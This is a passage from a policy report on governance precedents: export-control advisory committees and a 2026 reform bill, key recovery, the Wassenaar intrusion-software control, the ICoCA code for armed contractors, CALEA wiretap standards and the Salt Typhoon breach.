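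Both complaints can be accurate, because companies have other ways to reach the government. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for exporting certain chips to China, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. President Trump had announced a month earlier that Nvidia could sell one of its powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed him in person to loosen the controls. Timura and Toussaint, who advise exporters, suggest that the bureau's new leaders may be more open to industry's ideas than any in a generation, and recommend approaching them privately as one option.

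The loss of open sessions hurts small firms much more than others, because they are unlikely to get a meeting at the White House. A former official told Export Compliance Daily about two small freight forwarders who had dialled in to a session and made useful recommendations that the committee's own members might not have raised.

Open sessions also helped companies understand complicated rules. Misunderstandings can be costly. In June 2026, the German manufacturer Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, the bureau said that Bosch's small compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with a rule introduced in 2020. But the bureau was still holding long open sessions that year, so they do not reliably prevent such mistakes.

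In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which would be hard to explain if industry had captured the bureau. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Morrison Foerster warns in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that some of the provisions were unexpected and will have major effects on a wide range of industries. The rule took effect on publication, and its official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), allows 60 days for comments afterwards.

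A group's share of seats on these committees is a poor guide to its power. Industry held about 90% of the seats in the 1980s and still lost to the Pentagon on semiconductors. In 2026 the White House and other departments made the largest decisions on chips, tightening some controls and loosening others. This record suggests political control from above more than capture by either exporters or security agencies.

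### A bill to divide the seats

In April 2026 McCaul introduced H.R. 8284, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). It would require eight technical advisory committees, including one for computing and AI and another for robotics and autonomous systems, each with equal numbers of national security experts, industry specialists and academics. In June he proposed a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to a larger bill. The revision keeps the three groups but drops the equal split, so a committee of twenty industry specialists, one academic and one national security expert would satisfy it.

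| | August 2026 charter | H.R. 8284 as introduced | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Up to 50, with a balance of views | One third each from security, industry and academia | All three groups, in any proportion |
| Term | Industry members serve at most four consecutive years | Three years | Three years |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minutes | No duty to publish | To Congress within 30 days | No requirement |
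| Annual report | To the bureau | To four departments and Congress | To four departments and Congress |
| Duty to answer advice | None | None | None |

An equal split would only just meet ANSI's stricter rule of thumb on balance, and it might not produce three independent views. The bill does not define "national security expert", so a defence contractor's employee could qualify. Many academics also depend on company or Pentagon funding.

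The bill also reserves no seats for rights groups, although it says US policy is to keep American technology from helping foreign adversaries abuse human rights. Academics are the only members who might represent civil society.

Sending minutes to Congress would probably do more than the new seat formula to make officials take advice seriously. Legislators, who would otherwise depend on a yearly summary, could compare a committee's warnings with the final rule and question officials about the difference.

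Another clause would generally end the requirements in "is-informed" letters after 60 days unless the government published them. The bureau uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer, which can leave committees and competitors unaware of the restriction and unable to comment on it.

Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) reported the committee's approval of the bill in June. Bennet's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (2026) reported that Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a companion bill the same month. Modern Action lists referral to the Senate Banking Committee as the Senate bill's latest recorded step. The June amendment is marked as a discussion draft, and filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote.

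### The key-recovery committee

In 1996 the Commerce Department asked another committee, with 22 members, to develop a federal standard for key recovery, which would let police or intelligence agencies obtain the key to an encrypted message without the user's help. This policy may be impossible to carry out. In 1993 the Clinton administration had promoted a chip with key recovery, called Clipper, but few customers bought it. The administration then used export controls as an incentive, allowing companies to export encryption as strong as DES from the end of 1996 if they promised to develop products with key recovery.

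A key-recovery product can deposit a copy of the user's key with an outside agent, or attach to each message a copy of its key that only the agent can unlock. Both methods create problems:

- The receiving software must check that an attached copy is genuine, or users can evade the system by sending a false one.
- Competing products must all handle the copies in the same way, including products made abroad.
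- The agent's store of keys is a target for spies and criminals, yet the agent must answer official requests quickly at any hour.

Eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Diffie and Rivest, warned in 1997 that their field did not know how to build a secure system on the scale the government wanted. In June 1998, after about two years, the committee told the department that technical problems had prevented it from producing a usable standard.

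The department had asked the committee only how to build key recovery, but the committee's failure was also evidence on whether to build it. In September 1998 the government stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in order to export DES-strength products, and in January 2000 it let them export most consumer encryption after a technical review.

The committee deserves only a small part of the credit. Software companies had lobbied for years, and foreign competitors were selling strong encryption. Bernstein, the cryptographer who later fought the IETF over post-quantum encryption, had also won an appeals court ruling against the controls in 1999. Still, two years of work by a committee the government itself had chosen made it harder to argue that critics were exaggerating the difficulties.

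### The control on intrusion software

The other test case concerns hacking tools. European companies had sold them to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents, and many rights groups supported the goal of restricting such sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, coordinates export controls among its member states. In December 2013 its 41 members added "intrusion software" to the control list. Members agree on the list by consensus, but each has to put the controls into its own law.

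The text defined intrusion software as software designed to evade a device's protections and either extract data or change how a program runs. It controlled the products that create, deliver or command such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. It did not control the software itself, because victims would then have needed a licence to carry an infected laptop abroad.

Diplomats and officials had drafted these terms with too little help from security researchers, whose ordinary work also fits them. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the software's maker, which may be in another country. Companies also use intrusion tools to test their own defences. A researcher in Berlin might have needed a government licence before reporting a flaw to a company in California, and attackers could have used the flaw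 in the meantime.

The US bureau published its proposed version in May 2015 and invited comments, although the law allowed it to skip this step. It received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan, which had already adopted the control, because of uncertainty over the rules there.

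The bureau did not implement its proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate. This time the American delegation included security specialists from outside the government, among them Katie Moussouris, who had built Microsoft's programme that paid people for reporting flaws. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of information for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and narrowed the control on software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

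Public comment improved this rule. Commenters identified specific activities that the text would have harmed, and the revised text exempted those activities while keeping the control on commercial hacking tools.

The standing advisory system was less effective. Commerce had a technical advisory committee for information systems throughout this period, but it did not prevent the flawed text. Because the committee held closed sessions, outsiders cannot tell whether members warned officials, or whether anyone asked them before the United States agreed to the control in 2013. A committee dominated by hardware and telecommunications companies might not have known how vulnerability researchers work, whereas an open call for comments also reaches people who were not appointed.

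### How much of the advice can outsiders trace?

Committees have most clearly influenced details, or won recommendations that were easy for the government to adopt. In 2006 the bureau set up a committee of at most 12 members to review "deemed exports", the rule that sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it. According to a Federal Register notice, the committee would balance corporate, academic and national security perspectives, much like the split in H.R. 8284. In 2007 the committee recommended that the department replace the rule with a simpler system. The department kept the rule, but it did create a new expert committee on emerging technology, the forerunner of the one it rechartered in August 2026.

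Outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed most of the technical advice they received on chips and AI. Showing that a TAC changed a threshold would require the officials' first draft, the committee's recommendation and the final rule, and usually only the final rule is public. If a rule matches what companies wanted, the committee may have persuaded officials, the officials may already have agreed, or an executive may have lobbied the White House directly. If a rule ignores the companies, officials may have had intelligence that justified doing so. Non-disclosure agreements prevent members from explaining what happened, so outsiders cannot distinguish a closed committee that gives excellent advice from one that nobody consults.

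Open sessions solve this problem only if officials respond to what they hear. In June 2025 Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant, used one of the last long sessions to urge the bureau to replace or formally revoke a Biden-era rule on the worldwide sale of AI chips. The bureau had announced the previous month that it would not enforce the rule, but the text was still in the regulations, which left chip companies unsure what to follow. Laird told Export Compliance Daily that she never received an answer. The bureau formally revoked the rule in November 2026 but gave no sign of whether her request had played any part.

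## Did a standard written with rights groups change how armed contractors behave?

Private security is the closest precedent for companies, defence officials and civil society jointly writing rules on the use of force. Private security companies guard embassies, military bases, convoys and mines, often with armed staff and in countries with weak police and courts. Some of the rules for armed guards are now in contracts that companies must obey, whereas officials can ignore an export-control committee.

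### From Nisour Square to a code

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, shot and killed 17 people in Nisour Square, a busy Baghdad junction. A US jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019) attributes the industry's alarming early record in Iraq to a lack of oversight, poor management and an order from the occupation authority that gave American contractors immunity.

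Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began talks on private military and security companies in 2005. The talks produced the Montreux Document in September 2008, which explains how existing international law applies to these companies in armed conflict and recommends good practices for governments that hire, license or host them. It creates no new legal obligations. By 2018, 54 states and three international organisations supported it.

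The Montreux Document is addressed to states, so Switzerland and industry associations launched a separate International Code of Conduct for companies in November 2010. Governments, companies and civil society groups helped draft it. The Code allows guards to use firearms only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a crime that gravely threatens life. It bans torture, human trafficking and forced labour, and it requires companies to vet and train staff, report incidents and give outsiders a way to complain.

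The hardest argument was over where the Code should apply. Civil society groups wanted a broad scope, but according to MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, the companies won, and the Code covers only "complex environments", meaning unstable places where the state has largely lost the ability to enforce the law. The Code does not cover guards at a shopping centre in a stable country, even if they are armed.

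By 2013, 708 companies had signed the Code. Signing was easy because nobody yet checked whether a company kept its promises. In a *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, rights groups said the Code would be credible only if it had a complaints system that could secure a remedy for victims.

### The Pentagon commissions a standard

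The US Congress wanted a standard that auditors could check. A January 2011 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, gave the defence secretary 90 days to review any standards and certification processes the private sector had developed. The Department of Defense (2011) said the law required independent certification of its armed contractors and that the industry standard was still being written.

The department was paying for that work through a contract with ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, as Security Sales & Integration reported in *ASIS to Create Standard to Improve Private Security Performance*. The drafting committee had held its first meeting by May 2011, according to Security Magazine's *ASIS Begins Standards Development to Support Code of Conduct* (2011). ANSI approved the resulting standard, PSC.1, by April 2012, so the process took about a third as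 long as it does for an IETF standard.

The committee had more than 200 members from 24 countries, according to ASIS International (2012). MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, who contributed to the drafting, say business interests heavily dominated it. Members were classed as users of security services, providers of them, or people with a general interest. Users and providers mostly represented profit-making organisations, so a committee can give each category a third of the seats, as ANSI recommends for safety standards, and still leave rights groups far outnumbered. The Pentagon's funding was not supposed to give it extra influence over the text.

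PSC.1 is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how a company runs itself. An auditor checks for a human rights policy, an assessment of the risks to local people, training records, incident reports and a complaints procedure. These should make a wrongful shooting less likely and easier to trace, but an auditor can approve all of them without learning how guards behave at a checkpoint.

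The standard soon spread beyond the United States. ANSI's *ISO to Develop New Global Private Security Quality Management Standard* (2013) announced that ISO would use PSC.1 as the basis for an international version, with an ASIS official chairing the committee. The Pentagon funded that work too, and ISO published the result in 2015 as ISO 18788.

### An association with three equal groups

In September 2013, companies, governments and rights groups met in Geneva to launch the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which oversees the Code. *The Articles of Association* give each group four of the board's twelve seats. A decision normally needs eight votes, including at least two from each group, so any three directors from the same group can block it. Changes to the Code need approval from two thirds of each group in the full membership, which gives ten governments as much power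 over the text as nearly 200 companies.

This protects rights groups from being outvoted, but it also lets an absent group stop the board from acting. ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that too few voting industry directors attended the April meeting, so the board could discuss its business but could not formally adopt resolutions.

Oversight has three parts:

- **Certification.** A commercial auditor, hired by the company, checks it against PSC.1 or a related ISO standard. The company then sends ICoCA the certificate, the audit results and extra information on human rights. ICoCA's own certificate lasts three years.
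- **Monitoring.** ICoCA's staff collect public information and each company's assessment of itself, and can visit a site if they see a particular risk or a member asks them to. The board can demand corrections and suspend a company that doesn't make them.
- **Complaints.** Anyone harmed can complain to ICoCA, which usually directs them to a grievance procedure, often the company's own. If that procedure is unfair or useless, the board can recommend another one or propose mediation. It can suspend or expel a company that refuses to cooperate, but it cannot order compensation.

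The founders argued for nearly two years over how certification should work. Rights groups had not expected ICoCA to rely on commercial audits. Companies and governments insisted that ICoCA should not repeat checks an auditor had already made, and its articles now say so. According to MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, this discouraged ICoCA from examining how good the auditors were. Equal votes gave rights groups a strong position in ICoCA, but it had agreed to accept the results of the most important check largely without verifying them.

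ICoCA is also small. In 2024 it had no more than ten full-time staff and spent about 2 million Swiss francs, according to the audited accounts in its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). Governments supplied 54% of its income and company fees 39%. It ran a deficit that cut its reserves by more than half. Its member and affiliate companies operated in 106 countries and sea areas by October 2025, so staff can visit only a few sites a year.

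### How buyers made it binding

The Pentagon made PSC.1 binding by putting it into contracts. The Department of Defense's contract clause *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2015) requires companies to comply with PSC.1 and to pass the requirement on to their subcontractors. A 2016 Federal Register rule added ISO 18788 as an alternative. The clause applies abroad, in combat, peace operations and other operations that the Department of Defense specifies. Christopher Mayer, the Pentagon official responsible for policy on armed contractors, said in an ASIS press release quoted by Security Magazine that once the standard is in a contract, "compliance with the standard becomes enforceable under contract law."

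Under US contract rules, officials can also make a company pay to replace guards who break the rules, and can record the failure for use when the company bids again. A company that depends on Pentagon work has more to fear from this than from expulsion from ICoCA, the Geneva association where rights groups have a third of the votes. But the clause requires companies to follow the management standard, which a business-dominated committee wrote, and doesn't require them to join ICoCA.

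Other buyers have applied that pressure. The State Department announced in 2013 that it planned to require ICoCA membership in its next main contract for guards abroad. Some Swiss embassies require ICoCA certification in their contracts. In Uganda, every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a project led by TotalEnergies, must be an ICoCA member. ICoCA's staff told the board in April 2026 that tender requirements, especially in Iraq and Somalia, were the main reason for ICoCA's growth, and that clients drive about 90% of demand.

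ICoCA grew from 92 member companies in 2018, 16 of them certified, to 177 companies in October 2025, 85 of them certified. By April 2026 it had 189 companies. Most of the uncertified companies are affiliates, a lower tier that some never leave because they cannot afford certification or their clients don't ask for it. A buyer that accepts any link with ICoCA may therefore be hiring a company that no auditor has checked.

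Procurement can enforce a standard only if the buyer is willing to lose the supplier. The State Department depended on Blackwater to protect its diplomats, and it renewed the company's contract in April 2008, seven months after the killings. Iraq forced Blackwater out by refusing it an operating licence in January 2009. A defence ministry that relied on a single supplier of military AI could face the same problem.

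### Evidence from websites, complaints and one mine

The fullest academic evaluation found serious failures in the documents that are easiest to check. Between February and September 2018, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt examined the websites of all 16 companies that ICoCA had certified. The standards require companies to publish items such as a commitment to human rights and a complaints procedure for outsiders. No company met every requirement the researchers checked, and one met none of them.

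Two companies had no complaints procedure that outsiders could find and use. Seven had one but did not explain how it worked. Five had procedures aimed mainly at their own staff, although people living near a guarded site are at least as likely to need one. Some procedures were available only in English, or required a written complaint to a head office in another country. One link to a complaints page was broken for at least eight months.

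Some companies had also got worse since earlier checks, removing human rights policies or certificates they used to publish. This fits poorly with the theory behind the scheme, that companies adopt human rights rules for commercial reasons and gradually come to take them for granted.

The quality of a company's website does not prove whether its guards abuse people. The findings are stronger evidence against the auditors, because two commercial firms had certified all 16 companies even though anyone could have found the gaps online. Those firms compete for a small number of clients, who pay for their own audits, so strict audits could lose them business. Their methods are confidential, even from ICoCA.

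ICoCA's evidence is more favourable but mostly comes from the companies. In ICoCA's *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022), members reported fully meeting many of the Code's requirements. Their assessments of how their work affects human rights needed improvement, a weakness that MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt had also suspected. ICoCA says its feedback on such gaps often leads companies to change their policies.

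Complaints are rare. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* counts 48 from 2015 to 2024 and classes ten of them as Code violations. Two of the five complaints in 2024 concerned the use of force. In 2025 ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies, had seven active concerns about compliance and expelled nobody. As of early 2019, it had never suspended a company for breaking the Code. The industry puts armed guards in some of the world's most dangerous places, so complaints are probably rare more because few victims know of ICoCA or trust it than because few abuses occur.

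The most thorough check was ICoCA's first "field-based review" in December 2024, eleven years after the organisation's launch. UN human rights experts had raised allegations of abuse at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company provided the guards. ICoCA's staff interviewed guards, managers, police, civil society groups and community representatives. They found no credible evidence that the security company had taken part in abuses.

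That conclusion may be right, but the review covered only private security, not the police. People near a mine who suffer violence are likely to care little whether a company guard or a police officer was responsible. ICoCA gave its detailed report to the security company and Barrick but published only a summary, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

None of this shows whether abuses fell. A good test would compare incidents per guard before and after certification, and with those at uncertified companies in the same country. There is apparently no such published study, and no reliable international count of abuses by guards to base one on. Even a clear fall since 2007 would be hard to attribute to the Code, because the United States withdrew most of its forces and their supporting contractors from Iraq and later Afghanistan. The companies that joined early may also have been more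 careful already.

### A negative verdict on 40 similar bodies

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) assessed 40 international multi-stakeholder bodies, including ICoCA, and concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". Over a decade of research, MSI Integrity interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures. It found such bodies useful for building trust and sharing knowledge, but not for detecting abuses, punishing companies or compensating victims.

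Some of the criticisms fit ICoCA better than others.

| MSI Integrity's finding | ICoCA |
|---|---|
| Only 13% of bodies that disclose their governing members include people from affected groups | No seats reserved for them; rights groups hold a third |
| Almost a third have no complaints system | Has one, but cannot order compensation |
| Only 4 of 27 with a complaints system publish the number of complaints | Publishes totals |
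| Only 5 of the 20 oldest had recently measured their effect on the people they are meant to protect | Publishes no measure of whether abuses fell |

MSI Integrity accepts that its study's conclusions may not apply equally to all 40 bodies, two thirds of which deal with farming, forestry, fishing, mining or energy. Much of the evidence concerns procedures, so it can show that a body is badly designed to protect people but not how many people it failed to protect. A lack of evidence that these bodies work also doesn't prove that they fail.

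Bennett Freeman, a former US official who helped to create several of these bodies, replied in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that their founders meant to make a start where governments "could not, or would not, act", not to replace them. He added that it is hard to prove an abuse did not happen. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards bodies, agrees in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* that voluntary standards cannot replace regulation, but says the report could have done more to distinguish strong bodies from weak ones. Both Freeman and ISEAL have an interest in defending the model.

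Freeman's comparison favours the Code because the alternative, in Iraq in 2007, was contractors with legal immunity and little supervision. Even a weak complaints system was an improvement on that. But MSI Integrity worries mainly that governments will treat a voluntary body as a reason not to regulate. That did not quite happen here, because Congress required standards for the Pentagon's contractors while the Code's supporters were still designing ICoCA.

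Procurement also answers part of the criticism. MSI Integrity found that voluntary bodies can do little once a company stops cooperating. Contracts made the standard harder to ignore because a buyer can still withhold work. But the buyer has to know about the breach first, and the Pentagon's clause relies on the same kind of audit that passed those 16 companies, so contracts did not make violations much easier to detect.

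### Companies and clients outside the scheme

The most dangerous companies have little reason to join ICoCA. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, fought in Syria, Mali and the Central African Republic for clients who did not require human rights certification. UN investigators reported in 2023 that Malian troops and foreign fighters, widely identified as Wagner's, had killed at least 500 people in the Malian town of Moura in 2022. ICoCA could not threaten Wagner with expulsion because Wagner had never joined, and Wagner's clients wanted offensive combat, which the Code was not written to regulate.

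Only ten governments belong to ICoCA, up from three in 2017. They include the United States, Britain, Switzerland and two recent members, Belize and Panama. Iraq does not belong, although more member companies operate there than in any other country. ICoCA's staff told the board that years of trying to recruit governments had produced limited results.

Subcontracting leaves a gap in the scheme because a certified company can win a contract and pass the work to a smaller, uncertified firm. The Pentagon's clause covers subcontractors, but many private clients' contracts may not, and ICoCA lists closer oversight of subcontracting as a priority. The chain of companies can be long. A recruiter in Uganda, which ICoCA's staff call the world's largest exporter of security personnel, may supply guards to a foreign company that works for a client in a third country.

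ICoCA asks even less of clients, who can become non-voting observers by declaring support for its aims. No rule requires them to have a clean record. In 2026 some board members had concerns about one client's application, and the board agreed to develop a clearer process. ICoCA's staff suggested asking applicants for evidence of commitment, such as a reference to ICoCA in their purchasing documents. Without such a requirement, a mining company could advertise its connection with ICoCA while hiring uncertified guards.

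Technology companies are mostly outside as well. Security companies increasingly use drones and AI surveillance, and ICoCA has published guidance on both. In 2025, graduate students working with ICoCA recommended that the Code cover these tools and define security providers to include technology companies that test military products in war zones. ICoCA says it will continue to consider a revision. Changing the Code would require the support of two thirds of its member companies and two thirds of the governments and rights groups.

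## How were binding technical standards for wiretapping set?

The Pentagon made the armed contractors' standard binding through contracts, while Congress used a law for domestic wiretapping. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap when they have a court order. It is the closest American precedent for binding technical rules on a government's surveillance of its own people.

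Police had tapped ordinary phone lines for decades without much difficulty. Mobile networks and features such as call forwarding made wiretapping harder, and the FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which technology had kept police from fully carrying out authorized surveillance.

### A duty from Congress, a standard from industry

Congress wrote the duty in general terms. A phone company must be able to isolate one customer's calls, deliver the conversation and "call-identifying information" such as the numbers dialled to police, and protect the privacy of everything the court order does not cover. Industry writes the technical standard in consultation with police, regulators and consumers, and the Act does not let police dictate the design of equipment.

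The law treats a company that follows the industry standard as compliant, a protection called a "safe harbor". Companies may use another method, but without that protection. Those that fail to meet their legal duty risk fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Any government agency "or any other person" who considers the standard deficient can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to set requirements by rule. The FCC must then consider cost-effectiveness, privacy, household phone bills, new technology and the time companies need to comply. A party that dislikes the result can go to court. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the main ruling on the standard, the D.C. Circuit said this structure gives industry "the first crack" at the rules.

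The Act did not change the rules on court orders. Police need a warrant based on probable cause to listen to calls, but only a "pen register" order to collect the numbers a suspect dials. For that order, an officer certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation. Much of the fight over the standard was about how much information police could get with a pen register order.

### Two ballots with different voters

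A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) began drafting the wiretapping standard in early 1995. At industry's request, the FBI supplied a document in 1996 describing what police wanted. The final draft, in spring 1997, left out capabilities that the FBI considered essential. The "punch list" of these capabilities had 11 items at first and later nine.

According to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998), all participants could vote on the draft wiretapping standard, and law enforcement defeated it by voting unanimously against it. In *Law Enforcement Kills Wiretap Standard, CALEA Funds on Hold*, Gregson reported 186 "no" votes from law enforcement and 26 industry votes in favour. He called this the second such defeat, although the FCC describes only one. Wireless companies complained of ballot-stuffing. An FBI spokesman answered that state and local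 police had a right to be heard because the wiretapping law affected them too.

The subcommittee accepted some of the FBI's changes but none of the punch list. It then held a new ballot under TIA's own procedures, which let only members vote. No police agency was a member, and industry approved the draft unanimously. TIA and a second industry committee published it in December 1997 as an interim standard, J-STD-025.

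Between the two ballots, the text changed much less than the group of people voting on it. Neither ballot tested whether anyone had answered the other side's objections, which the IETF's rough consensus process is supposed to do. Privacy groups would have lost under both procedures. Three of them told the FCC that the drafting had been effectively closed to anyone outside industry and law enforcement.

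### Petitions from both sides

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, petitioned the FCC on 26 March 1998, arguing that the standard gave police too much. The Justice Department and the FBI filed the next day, arguing that it gave police too little.

CDT objected to two features that industry had already accepted. One reported which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call, which CDT said would turn phones into tracking devices. The other concerned messages that a network sends in packets, each labeled with an address. The standard had companies deliver the whole packet, so police with only a pen register order might receive the message's content as well as the address.

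The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999), issued that August, kept both features and granted six of the nine additions the FBI had requested, two of them in part. Telephone associations and CDT then jointly challenged the order in the appeals court, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a separate challenge. On 15 August 2000 the court struck down four of the six additions and sent them back to the FCC. The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) reinstated all four.

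| What police would receive | FCC, 1999 | Court, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requested by the FBI** | | | |
| Digits dialled after a call connects | Granted | Struck down | Reinstated, with an off switch |
| Who joins, leaves or is on hold in a conference call | Granted | Struck down | Reinstated |
| The suspect's use of features such as call forwarding | Granted | Struck down | Reinstated |
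| Network signals such as busy tones | Granted | Struck down | Reinstated |
| Conversations on the suspect's conference calls | Granted in part | Not challenged | Kept |
| Timing data to match call records with conversations | Granted in part | Not challenged | Kept |
| Confirmation that a tap is working | Refused | Not challenged | |
| A tone showing that the delivery line is working | Refused | Not challenged | |
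| Notice of changes to the suspect's phone features | Refused | Not challenged | |
| **Already in the industry standard** | | | |
| Location of the nearest antenna | Kept | Upheld | |
| Packet data | Kept | Upheld | |

The court held that the FCC had not given adequate reasons for the four capabilities, but it did not rule that police could never have them. Industry's standard defined call-identifying information in terms of telephone numbers, and the FCC had expanded the term to cover busy signals and callers on hold without explaining what was wrong with that definition.

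The FCC had also dismissed the cost. Five suppliers expected to earn $916 million from the basic standard and $414 million from the punch list. The FCC called the extra cost of each item "not so exorbitant" but did not say what cost it would consider exorbitant.

The FCC's treatment of privacy was weakest on dialled digits. After a call connects, people key in bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers as well as telephone numbers. The FCC recognised the privacy risk but required companies to be able to hand over all these digits. Its lawyer told the judges that it had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

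In 2002 the FCC gave fuller reasons for requiring the four capabilities. It estimated that they would cost each household with a landline a one-time charge of at most about $1.20. It left courts to decide which kind of order police needed to collect dialled digits, and required companies to be able to switch off the capability that collected them.

By 2002, the cost argument against the FCC's six additions had also weakened. In May 2000, three months before the court ruled, TIA had published a revised standard that included the additions, and five manufacturers had built all six into a single software upgrade. The FCC could therefore say that removing some of them might save little, which made the court victory worth less.

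### Missed deadlines

Companies were supposed to comply by 25 October 1998. The FCC moved the date to 30 June 2000 because no available technology could meet the requirements in time. It set a later deadline of 30 September 2001 for the punch list, suspended that deadline, and then settled on 30 June 2002. Many companies then obtained or sought individual extensions to 2004 and 2006.

*The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the government had spent more than $450 million, mostly on software licences for phone companies. The FBI estimated that only 10% to 20% of landline switches, the machines that connect calls, had the software turned on. The figure was about 50% for wireless switches installed before 1995 and 90% for newer ones.

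The landline figure overstates the failure, because almost 90% of wiretaps were on wireless networks by then. The auditors also found that the Act had greatly shortened the time police needed to start a tap. But they could not confirm any of the percentages, because companies had no duty to report whether they complied, and even the FCC did not know how many companies existed.

The FBI had never asked a court to enforce the Act. Its officials said they could not, because extensions covered the newer equipment and the law treated older equipment as compliant until the government paid to upgrade it. An industry representative concluded instead that the Justice Department had never found a case it could prove. The fine of $10,000 a day therefore remained only a threat, which the extensions greatly weakened.

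The auditors blamed the delay mainly on the fight over the standard. The FBI complained that industry controlled the drafting and that its own opinion counted as one vote. In 2003 it stopped actively participating in work on a standard for wireless data. Representatives of one phone company thought the FBI slowed the process by opposing any standard that didn't include everything it wanted. One of them suggested that the FBI get basic requirements approved first and add to them later.

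### The IETF's refusal

While the FCC and the phone companies were in court, the IETF faced the same question. Telephone calls were moving onto the internet, and in 1999 participants in a working group on telephone switches asked whether to build in wiretapping. The IETF's leaders opened a mailing list for the whole organisation to discuss it. Nearly 500 people subscribed, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington that November. In a show of hands, few supported adding wiretapping and many opposed it, but a large share abstained.

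In RFC 2804, published in May 2000, the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It gave several reasons:

- National laws on wiretapping differ, so an international body is the wrong place to implement them.
- Wiretapping features make a system more complex, and complexity almost always creates security flaws.
- Somebody has to protect access to the wiretap itself.
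- Existing network features already allow a good deal of tapping when users do not encrypt their messages, and no engineering solution would help when they do.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is moral, because its participants disagreed. It encouraged companies to publish their interception designs so that others could look for flaws. Cisco published its design in an IETF document in 2004, with a note that such designs belong to individual vendors and are not a subject for IETF standards.

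The refusal did not stop internet wiretapping, because equipment makers and telephone standards bodies developed the features instead. A voluntary body can therefore achieve only so much by declining a task. But the refusal did keep wiretapping features out of the body's own standards, which are used in countries with very different privacy protections, and it put a security warning on record.

### Salt Typhoon

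The warning proved right in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders used the interception software in Vodafone Greece's switches to tap about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

A much larger breach became public in the United States in 2024. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, have links to China's Ministry of State Security, according to the Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that they broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, in search of phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

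The hackers exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment and could have stolen call records even if Congress had never passed the Act. The interception systems were an additional and unusually valuable target, but the public evidence doesn't show that the hackers got in through them.

The process that produced J-STD-025 gave this risk little attention. The standard called for safeguards against unauthorised access at the point where a network copies calls, but its scope excluded the controls that a phone company uses to run its taps. Separate FCC rules dealt mainly with supervising phone companies' own staff and keeping records.

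The FCC considered only the disputes that petitioners raised, which concerned location, packet data and the punch list. All of these were about what police should receive, not how to keep a foreign government out. The FCC counted the cost of the software in detail, but its reasoning included no comparable estimate of the damage from a break-in.

Later warnings did not produce binding rules either. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government learned four years earlier of weaknesses that had created a "perilous" situation. The US cybersecurity agency gave the warning in a report that the government withheld, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

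In January 2025 the FCC read the 1994 Act broadly, ruling that the Act itself obliges phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. That November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling by two votes to one and chose to rely on voluntary commitments from the companies. The Act still requires the companies to give police access for wiretaps.

### A commission on forensic science

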